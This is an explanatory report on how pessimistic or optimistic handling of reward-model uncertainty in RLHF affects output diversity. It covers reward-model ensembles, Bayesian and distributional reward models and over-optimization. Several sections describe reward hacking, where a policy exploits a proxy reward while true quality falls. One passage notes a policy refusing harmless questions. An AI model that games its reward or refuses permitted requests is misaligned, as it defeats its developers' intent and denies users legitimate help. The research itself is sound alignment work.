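# How Pessimism and Optimism About Uncertain Rewards Affect the Diversity of Language Model Outputs

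## Reward models, over-optimization and output diversity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. It relies on a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI preferences to give each response to a prompt a numerical score. The scores are estimates that are least reliable for responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. When a score is uncertain, developers can lower it, which is called pessimism, or raise it so that the language model tries the response, which is called optimism. Either choice changes which responses the trained model produces, and therefore how varied its output is.

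### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person (or another AI) picks the better one, and the developer collects thousands of such choices. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the standard method. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that a labeler prefers response A to response B with probability

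P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The predicted probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 can mean different things on different prompts.

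### The training objective and its optimum

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The reference model, π_ref, is the same model before reinforcement learning. If training did nothing but raise the average score, the best policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring response. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and maximize

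average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favors responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and the penalty should keep the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

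The best policy under this objective has an exact form, and the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes only a few lines. For a fixed prompt, write the objective as a sum over responses y and differentiate with respect to π(y), with a constant λ to make the probabilities add to one. Setting the result to zero gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

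Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. The policy keeps the reference model's distribution and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward.

An example with two responses shows how strong that exponential is. Suppose A and B are equally good, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward model mistakenly scores A higher by 0.2. In the optimal policy, the ratio of A to B is exp(0.2/β). At β = 1 the split is 55 to 45, the same split that a reward gap of 0.2 predicts among labelers comparing the two. Developers often set β far lower. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 0.05, which makes the ratio exp(4), or about 55 to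 1. A then takes 98% of the output, so a reward error that would barely show up in a comparison test can nearly eliminate one of two equally good answers. Doubling the error to 0.4 raises the ratio to nearly 3,000 to 1.

GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimizes it. They find this in common settings such as a low β or a task where every correct answer earns the same reward. When rewards are equal, the exponential factors in the formula cancel, so a correct answer that was fifty times rarer than another in the reference model stays fifty times rarer.

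### Best-of-N and over-optimization

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the developer samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. This moves the output away from the reference distribution by a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Because the divergence grows slowly with N, best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference distribution even with many samples.

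Both methods rely on a score that only approximates quality. As optimization raises the score, true quality eventually stops rising and then falls, an effect known as over-optimization or reward hacking. Most later work copies the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later declined while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b), where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Reinforcement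 learning gave a similar curve, d(a − b log d).

Larger proxy models and more labels improved the gold score. The KL penalty did not improve it at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the experiment as the closest precedent for its work, and defines over-optimization strictly, as the regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. The gold model is a convenient stand-in for human raters, but its labels in 2022 contained no noise because the response with the higher gold score always won, whereas people are less consistent.

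### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward score can be uncertain because the reward model was trained on too little data. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. In the 2022 experiments, proxy reward models of every size predicted the gold model's labels hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data beyond that point. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a well-trained reward model scores a kind of response that was missing from its training pairs.

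Aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement or noise in the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons. If 60% of people prefer a short summary and 40% a detailed one, collecting more labels would measure that split more precisely but would not change it.

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent disagreement among people, since a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4, but it cannot represent the reward model's own uncertainty about what people prefer. With only a single score per response, a small gap may reflect either one, so pessimism and optimism both need a further signal to distinguish them.

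### Measuring output diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's responses differ, and researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree.

| Measure | Calculation | More variety means |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p log p over the possible outputs | a higher value |
| Distinct-n | different n-word sequences as a share of all n-word sequences | a higher value |
| Self-BLEU | overlap in word sequences between each response and the rest of the set, averaged | a lower value |
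| Embedding similarity | average cosine similarity between vectors that represent the responses' meaning | a lower value |
| Pass@k | share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts | a higher value, at equal accuracy |

In the example with two responses, entropy falls from 1 bit at 50–50 to 0.13 bits at 98–2. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice researchers compute entropy over the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) used the first token of the response, which depends only on the prompt, and found that its entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning while the responses grew more alike in meaning and style.

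Distinct-n and self-BLEU measure only how varied the wording is. Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, so many researchers now use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams. Even the corrected score can mislead about how varied the content is. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories from a base model, which had only been pretrained, with stories from a fully trained reasoning model. The reasoning model's stories varied more in wording but less in content. The corrected distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance (one minus similarity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

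Pass@k applies only where answers can be checked, and it measures skill as well as variety. A model that gets better at a problem scores higher even if it always answers the same way. A clearer sign of lost variety is a model that improves on single attempts but gets worse when allowed many. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, late in reinforcement learning, a model had solved fewer of its training questions than the base model had with the same number of samples.

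Measured diversity also depends on which responses are compared. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity within a prompt by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the results, and diversity across prompts by pooling one response from each prompt and scoring the pool. An assistant that opens every answer with the same phrase scores lower on diversity across prompts, even if the rest of each answer changes from sample to sample.

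Diversity alone doesn't make responses useful, since random tokens are as diverse as text can be. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted only outputs that passed a quality bar. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, a program counted if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as different if their outputs differed. Models trained on preferences often looked less diverse than the others on ordinary measures, yet they produced more distinct working programs per batch, because they wrote many more working programs, even though those programs were somewhat more alike. Karouzos and colleagues did a related calculation on tasks with checkable answers, measuring how much of the drop in diversity came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions,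 83% of the drop remained when only correct answers were counted, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. Depending on the task, then, a drop in diversity can mostly reflect less variety among correct answers or mostly reflect fewer mistakes.

### What preference training does to diversity

The standard early evidence is a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, with RLHF started from the fine-tuned model. RLHF outputs for the same prompt were far less diverse in wording and embedding distance, while the drop across prompts was small. The researchers also tested whether the summaries contradicted one another and found no meaningful difference within or across prompts. Best-of-16 sampling, which uses a reward model without reinforcement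 learning, was about as diverse across prompts as the fine-tuned model, or more so, which suggests that the reward model alone does not explain the loss.

When they raised β, diversity among outputs for the same prompt fell further, even though the formula for the optimal policy implies that a larger β should pull the policy back toward the reference model and restore some variety. The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, and a real training run may stop well short of it. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes the policy than to the result of any one run.

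Later work confirms the drop in diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on the same summarization task, RLHF cut the distinct-n score of the small open model Gemma-2B from 0.40 to 0.21 and raised embedding similarity from 0.54 to 0.70. Scores for three other models changed in the same directions. On general instructions, Gemma-2B's distinct-n score fell much less, from 0.19 to 0.17.

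Work from 2026 shows that supervised fine-tuning also narrows the output a great deal, before any preference data is used. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) scores diversity by how hard each response is for a separate language model to predict when given the others. For the open model OLMo-2-7B, the average score fell from 0.48 in the base model to 0.33 after supervised fine-tuning. It then fell to 0.29 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and to 0.28 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In the newer Olmo 3 family, Karouzos and colleagues found that the preference stage removed 23% of the base model's embedding diversity in the version that answers directly, but only 4% in the reasoning version, which had already lost 62% to supervised fine-tuning. Changing how a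 reward model's scores handle uncertainty can affect only the training that uses those scores, so it cannot restore diversity already lost to supervised fine-tuning.

The choice between pessimism and optimism could matter a good deal within that stage. Pessimism lowers the reward estimate where it is uncertain, for example by using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models that score the same response. Optimism raises the estimate, for example by adding an exploration bonus for uncertain or rarely sampled responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the two can come from nearly the same formula with the sign reversed. Like any other change in reward, either adjustment has an exponential effect on a response's relative probability. At β = 0.05, subtracting 0.2 from an uncertain response's reward makes that response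 55 times less likely relative to the others, and adding 0.2 makes it 55 times more likely.

Pessimism may suppress unusual responses, good and bad alike, because they have the fewest similar examples in the training data. Optimism may preserve them. But pessimism could also increase diversity. An over-optimized policy may collapse onto one overrated formula, and a penalty that corrects the overrating could leave more room for other responses. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the uncertainty estimate is high for flawed responses or only for unfamiliar ones.

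## Estimating how uncertain a reward score is

Most methods for estimating uncertainty produce a number, u, alongside the reward score r. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing these methods, combines the two into an interval from r − c·u to r + c·u, where the developer chooses c. Pessimism uses the lower end of the interval, and optimism uses the upper end. Methods can give widely different values of u for the same response, so the effect of pessimism or optimism on that response depends on which method is used.

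### Training several reward models

The most common method is to train the reward model several times on the same preference pairs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. The average of the models' scores serves as r and their standard deviation as u. The models tend to give different scores where the training data constrain the score only loosely.

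*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares the scores that ten reward models, trained under identical conditions, gave the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For the responses that labelers preferred, the median variance ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Part of that variance comes from constant offsets between models, which cancel when the rejected response's score is subtracted from the preferred response's. The variance of this difference was smaller, averaging 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. The raw standard deviation therefore overstates how much the models disagree about which response is better.

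A full ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to train as a single model, and all five must be held in memory during reinforcement learning. It also misses errors that all the members share because they were trained on the same data or started from the same pretrained model, so some researchers also vary the pretraining seed.

A design that needs less compute shares most of the network. The shared backbone, a language model without its output layer, turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Several small heads then each turn the embedding into a score. In the version that *RewardUQ* describes, the loss has two extra terms. One pulls each head toward its own random starting weights, so the heads stay different where the training data don't make them agree. The other pushes the two scores in each training pair toward a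 sum of zero, which removes the arbitrary constants.

If the backbone is frozen, the heads add almost no computation, but they all receive the same embedding. When the backbone gives an odd response nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, each head scores the two responses about the same, and u stays low. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three linear heads on a shared backbone with three separate reward models, using the lowest of the three scores in each case. The resulting policies earned similar gold reward. But *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites another team's finding that last-layer ensembles bring only limited gains in best-of-N sampling. The results may differ because Ahmed and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned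 the shared backbone along with the heads.

### LoRA ensembles and UP-RLHF

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between full copies and separate heads. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Each ensemble member has its own A and B, and training changes only these, often less than 1% of the model's parameters. Because the corrections are inside the network, members can differ in the features they compute as well as in the final score.

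*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the members of a plain LoRA ensemble were too alike to give a useful uncertainty estimate. One likely reason is that LoRA initializes the matrix B to zero, so every member's correction starts at zero. The paper's method, UP-RLHF, adds a term to the loss that makes the members differ more.

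If each member's A has k rows, stacking the matrices of N members gives a matrix with N·k rows. Its rank, the number of independent directions the rows span, is at most k if the members are identical and can reach N·k if they are not. Rank is too hard to optimize directly, so the researchers used the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divided it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so that larger weights alone do not raise the result. For example, if two members have one row each, both of length 1, and the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0 and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is about 1.41. Training favors a higher ratio, while the rest of the loss fits the members' average score to the preference data. The uncertainty u is the standard deviation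 of the members' scores.

This term acts on weights rather than scores, and its strength does not depend on whether the data cover a given kind of response. The construction does not guarantee that members disagree where they should, so the case for it depends on experimental results.

With five members on a Llama2-7B backbone, the diverse ensemble predicted 72.0% of human choices in a dialogue dataset, compared with 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model. The diverse ensemble's trainable parameters amounted to only 1.25% of the number in the full model. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller model, both ensembles reached 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the single model.

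The difference between the ensembles was clearer during reinforcement learning. The plain ensemble's u rose steeply until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50, which made good responses hard to tell from those of an over-optimized policy at higher divergence. The diverse ensemble's u rose gradually over the whole range. However, a summarization policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average score alone still over-optimized. Subtracting a multiple of u from that score stopped the decline in gold reward, on average over four seeds.

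Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too heavy on good responses near the training distribution. They also suggest that it limits exploration of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad. They measured gold reward and KL divergence but not output diversity, so they don't show how large this effect is.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model replaces the single best set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, which gives a distribution over scores. Computing the distribution over weights exactly is infeasible for a language model, so Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights after ordinary training.

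Training first finds the most probable weights. The method then estimates how sharply the probability falls as the weights move away from that peak. The more gently it falls, the more uncertain the weights are, because many values fit the data almost equally well. The method represents this uncertainty with a Gaussian centered at the peak, whose covariance Σ is the inverse of the curvature there. It then treats the score as a linear function of small changes in the weights, which gives each response a Gaussian distribution over scores. The mean of this distribution is the ordinary score, and its variance is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.

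This variance is large when a response has features that varied little in the training pairs. Suppose a score is w₁ times a response's clarity plus w₂ times its use of dialect, and the training pairs vary a lot in clarity but hardly at all in dialect. The data might leave a variance of 0.01 on w₁ and 1 on w₂, with the two weights independent. A response with clarity 1 and no dialect then has a score variance of 0.01. An equally clear response with dialect 1 has a variance of 1.01, so its standard deviation is about ten times as large.

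Yang and colleagues tested the method on best-of-N sampling with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting by the ordinary score eventually lowered the gold score as N grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the ordinary score improved the results considerably. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved on the ensemble. That last result makes sense because a Gaussian around one peak leaves out very different sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and separately trained members can find some of them. The Laplace method needs only one trained model, but it requires a curvature estimate, plus a gradient for every response.

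Last-layer posteriors take even less compute, because they freeze the backbone and treat only the final linear layer as uncertain. The score is θᵀφ, where φ is the embedding and θ the layer's weights, so its variance is φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the covariance of θ. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, Σ has about 4 million entries, far fewer than a language model has parameters. As with several heads on a frozen backbone, if the embedding does not capture what is unusual about a response, the variance will not reflect it.

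### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also learn to output its own spread. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model two outputs per response, a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. Their model, PURM, predicts a preference by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over all the reward gaps z that the two distributions allow:

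P(A over B) = ∫ sigmoid(z) · N(z; μ_A − μ_B, √(σ_A² + σ_B²)) dz,

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and standard deviation.

Training maximizes the probability of the labelers' choices, as usual, and needs no labels for σ. If a labeler preferred A and the model scores A higher by 2, the probability of that choice is 88% with no spread and 77% with a combined spread of 2, so training narrows the distributions. If the model instead scores A lower by 2, the same spread raises the probability from 12% to 23%, so training widens them. σ therefore grows where labels contradict the model's ranking. In line with this, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, classifies the variance of a reward distribution as aleatoric and the spread of a Bayesian posterior over weights as epistemic.

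PURM does not use σ directly as its uncertainty. It measures how much a response's distribution overlaps those of other responses, with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

√(2σ_Aσ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) · exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²))).

Two identical distributions have an overlap of 1, while two with standard deviations of 1 and means 4 apart have an overlap of 0.14. A response's u is its average overlap with a large number of other responses. A response scoring far above the rest therefore has a low u, even if the reward model has badly overrated it.

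Sun and colleagues tested this measure in two ways. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, u rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model learned the opposite preference. They also found that u was higher on unfamiliar data (mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets) than on chat data. A five-model ensemble showed neither pattern clearly. However, neither test shows that a change in σ caused the rise in u, because average overlap also rises if a model gives all responses similar means, even with σ unchanged.

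In reinforcement learning with PURM and u as a penalty, the policy's win rate against GPT-4o peaked at 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for a standard reward model and 50.3% for the best of three ways of using the ensemble. A penalty five times as large kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. In two examples, the PURM policy answered harmless questions, such as how to get free clothes, that the policy trained on the standard reward model refused.

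Spread is hard to learn from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a close relative of PURM in which the predicted preference depends only on the gap in means divided by the combined spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation then changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale. Doubling does change PURM's predictions, because PURM uses a sigmoid, but a gap of 2 with a spread of 2 still gives the same 77% prediction as a gap of 1.23 with no spread.

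Their remedy is to label each response on its own against two quality thresholds. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1. Its mean is then 1, and the 84% chance puts 0 one standard deviation below the mean, so its standard deviation is also 1. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges, so any errors those models make carry over into the estimate.

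### Calibration

A reward model's probabilities are calibrated if responses given a 70% chance of winning a comparison win about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency across bins, weighted by bin size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% for its best 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 26.7% for the baseline.

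ECE figures depend heavily on how researchers compute them. Zhai and colleagues report 0.485 for their diverse ensemble on Llama2-7B, 0.496 for the plain LoRA ensemble and 0.515 for the single model. These are high, since a model that was certain of every answer and right 70% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.3. The figures probably reflect how Zhai and colleagues rescaled and binned the reward gaps, so they are useful only for comparing those models with one another.

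A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell easy cases from hard ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model that always predicts the dataset's average accuracy has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, is sensitive to this ability. If the average accuracy is 70%, always predicting 70% gives a Brier score of 0.21, and a model that can distinguish easy cases from hard ones scores lower.

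These tests evaluate the predicted preference, not u. To test u, *RewardUQ* converts the reward intervals into upper and lower bounds on each preference probability and checks whether the observed frequencies fall outside them. Bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass, so it also counts how often the reward intervals for two responses do not overlap, and how often the model ranks those pairs correctly or incorrectly. Model size and the choice of starting model affected performance most, and most earlier work could have benefited from different choices, such as starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests u more directly by ranking examples by u and measuring prediction error on the less uncertain half, where errors should be small if u is useful.

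All of these measures are averages, and unusual responses are rare. If they make up 1% of a test set and the model's probabilities for them are off by 40 percentage points, they add only 0.4 points to the ECE. Good calibration on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the unusual responses, which matter most for diversity.

### What a high value means for an unusual response

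Suppose a reward model gives a high u to a short story written as a series of shop receipts. The uncertainty may be epistemic, because the training data contain few stories like it, or aleatoric, because raters disagreed about many such stories. Or the story may be hard to judge, perhaps because its plot depends on arithmetic that few raters check. In that case, better-informed raters would help, but more labels from the same raters might not.

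*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models do little to distinguish these cases, predicting similar rewards for pairs that divide annotators and pairs on which annotators agree. Detecting a real split takes several labels per pair. If 60% of people prefer one response, the share of five raters who prefer it has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With 100 raters, the standard deviation is still 5 points.

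The estimators behave differently once data are plentiful. Disagreement among ensemble members trained on the same labels should shrink even when raters are split, because every member learns the same split. A Bayesian posterior narrows too. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison with predicted probability p adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 at 99 to 1. At a given difference in features, closely contested comparisons therefore reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. PURM's u instead rises with the share of conflicting labels, as the label-reversal test shows, so more labels with the same degree of conflict would probably not remove it.

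An estimator that combines uncertainty from lack of data with uncertainty from rater disagreement will assign high uncertainty to divisive creative work however much data it has. Suppose lack of data contributes a standard deviation of 1/√n after n labels, and rater disagreement contributes 0.2 for a conventional poem and 1.0 for an experimental one. Adding the variances gives a total standard deviation u of 0.37 for the conventional poem and 1.05 for the experimental one after 10 labels, and 0.20 and 1.00 after 10,000. If the developer subtracts a quarter of u from the reward, with β = 0.05, the penalty makes the experimental poem 29 times less likely relative to the conventional one after 10 labels and 55 times less likely after 10,000. The penalty gap grows because the extra data reduces u by almost half for the conventional poem but by only about 5% for the experimental one.

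A developer might still want such a penalty, since caution may be sensible if a third of raters find a joke cruel. But that is a decision about whose preferences count, and the developer should make it deliberately, not as a side effect of a method meant to correct for missing data.

Researchers studying heterogeneous feedback try to separate differences among raters from lack of data. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap between two responses by a reliability factor that depends on the rater's background. With a gap of 1, a rater with a factor of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. They fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 raters. They estimated that people somewhat familiar with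 language models were more reliable than the baseline group, and that people unsure whether they had used one directly were less reliable.

The resulting intervals around each reward allow for uncertainty about the raters, but they shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons grows. In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the method counted this as a tie. For two answers to a request for a cocktail recipe, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so one answer clearly won. Both intervals are about 2.3 wide, so the creative pair tied because its scores were closer, not because they were more uncertain. The tie also may not reflect a difference in taste, since one review got its film's cast wrong and an informed rater could have caught the error.

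Liu and colleagues' model assumes that all raters share one true reward, which some follow more reliably than others. A group that consistently likes experimental poetry when most raters dislike it would therefore look unreliable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) drops that assumption and builds an ensemble whose members represent different people's preferences. If 40% of annotators prefer a response, about 40% of the members should too. Disagreement in such an ensemble reflects a real division of opinion, so using it as u would penalize responses because people disagree about them.

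A reward model can also output the predicted preference and the amount of evidence separately. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does this with a Beta distribution over the probability that a rater prefers one response. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 50%, but the first has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which represents ignorance, and the second has one of 5 points, which represents strong evidence of an even split. However, the evidence term in this model may not measure how familiar a response is, because the training loss for a single comparison is lowest at an evidence level that depends only on the number of example preferences in the prompt and a fixed weight.

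For separate measurements to help, the developer must also use them differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies general reinforcement learning agents, measures disagreement among value estimates and variability among annotators separately, but uses both to adjust an action's score for reliability. Applied to language models, that rule would still lower the score of a poem that divides its readers, even after thousands of them had rated it.

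## Lowering the reward where the models disagree

An ensemble produces several scores for each response, but best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning need a single number. Most work on pessimism starts from three rules that Coste and colleagues compared in 2023. For k members with scores R₁ to R_k, the combined score is one of these:

- the mean, μ = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores
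- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ², where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from μ and the developer chooses λ

Suppose four members score a bad response 0 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 10. The mean is 2, so the policy can still gain reward from the fifth member's mistake. The minimum is 0, and taking the minimum prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6, which is lower than any member's score.

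The minimum needs no tuning, but it ignores how many members gave a low score. A response that one member scores 0 and four score 10 gets the same reward as a response that all five score 0. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found the minimum inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. When the gaps between members' scores double, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so subtracting the standard deviation penalizes large disagreements less than subtracting the variance.

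### Putting the scores on a common scale

The minimum and the variance make sense only if a given score means the same thing for every member. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so the constant can differ between members. In the table below, two members score three responses, and the first member's constant is 2 higher than the second's.

| Response | Raw scores | Raw minimum | Raw variance | Scores on a common scale | Minimum | Variance |
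|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

The members agree only on A and disagree about C as much as they do about B, although the raw scores make C look like the safest choice. The mean avoids this problem because the members' different constants shift the mean of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

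Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by pulling the two scores in each preference pair toward a sum of zero. The shared-backbone ensembles in *RewardUQ* use the same method. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, have no free constant, so they need no correction.

The same problem arises in DPO, where each trained policy π implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref) plus an unknown constant per prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of the rewards implied by several such policies. To correct for the constants, it first subtracts from each policy's implied reward the average for held-out responses to the same prompt. Putting the minimum into the formula for the optimal policy then cancels both β and π_ref. Apart from the correction, each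 response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it. This can reduce diversity sharply. If one policy splits its output between A and B, and another between A and C, the combined policy produces only A.

The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a developer would have to halve λ to keep the same balance.

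### One formula for pessimism and optimism

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat a response's reward r as a random variable with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imagined adversary may replace p with another distribution Q that lowers the average reward, but must pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The effective reward, r̃, is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

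r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The solution uses the same calculus as the formula for the optimal policy. Differentiating with respect to Q(r), with a constant c to make the probabilities add to one, gives

r + β(log(Q(r)/p(r)) + 1) − c = 0.

The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Taking logarithms gives log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C, so the adversary pays −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding the average reward E_Q*[r] cancels the first term and leaves

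r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything, and r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changes cost almost nothing, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and r̃ approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is negative when a few scores are far below the rest. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the second is zero. That leaves μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

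Optimism reverses the signs inside and outside the logarithm:

r̃ = β log E_p[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian.

This version follows from the optimal policy, which multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, one can average this multiplier over the possible values of r and find the certain reward that would give the same result. That reward is never below μ, because raising r increases the exponential more than lowering r by the same amount decreases it. Replacing the adversary with a helper who raises the reward under the same KL penalty gives the same formula. The mathematics therefore does not determine which sign to use. A developer has reason to choose pessimism if the main fear is being misled by overrated responses, and optimism if it is missing underrated ones.

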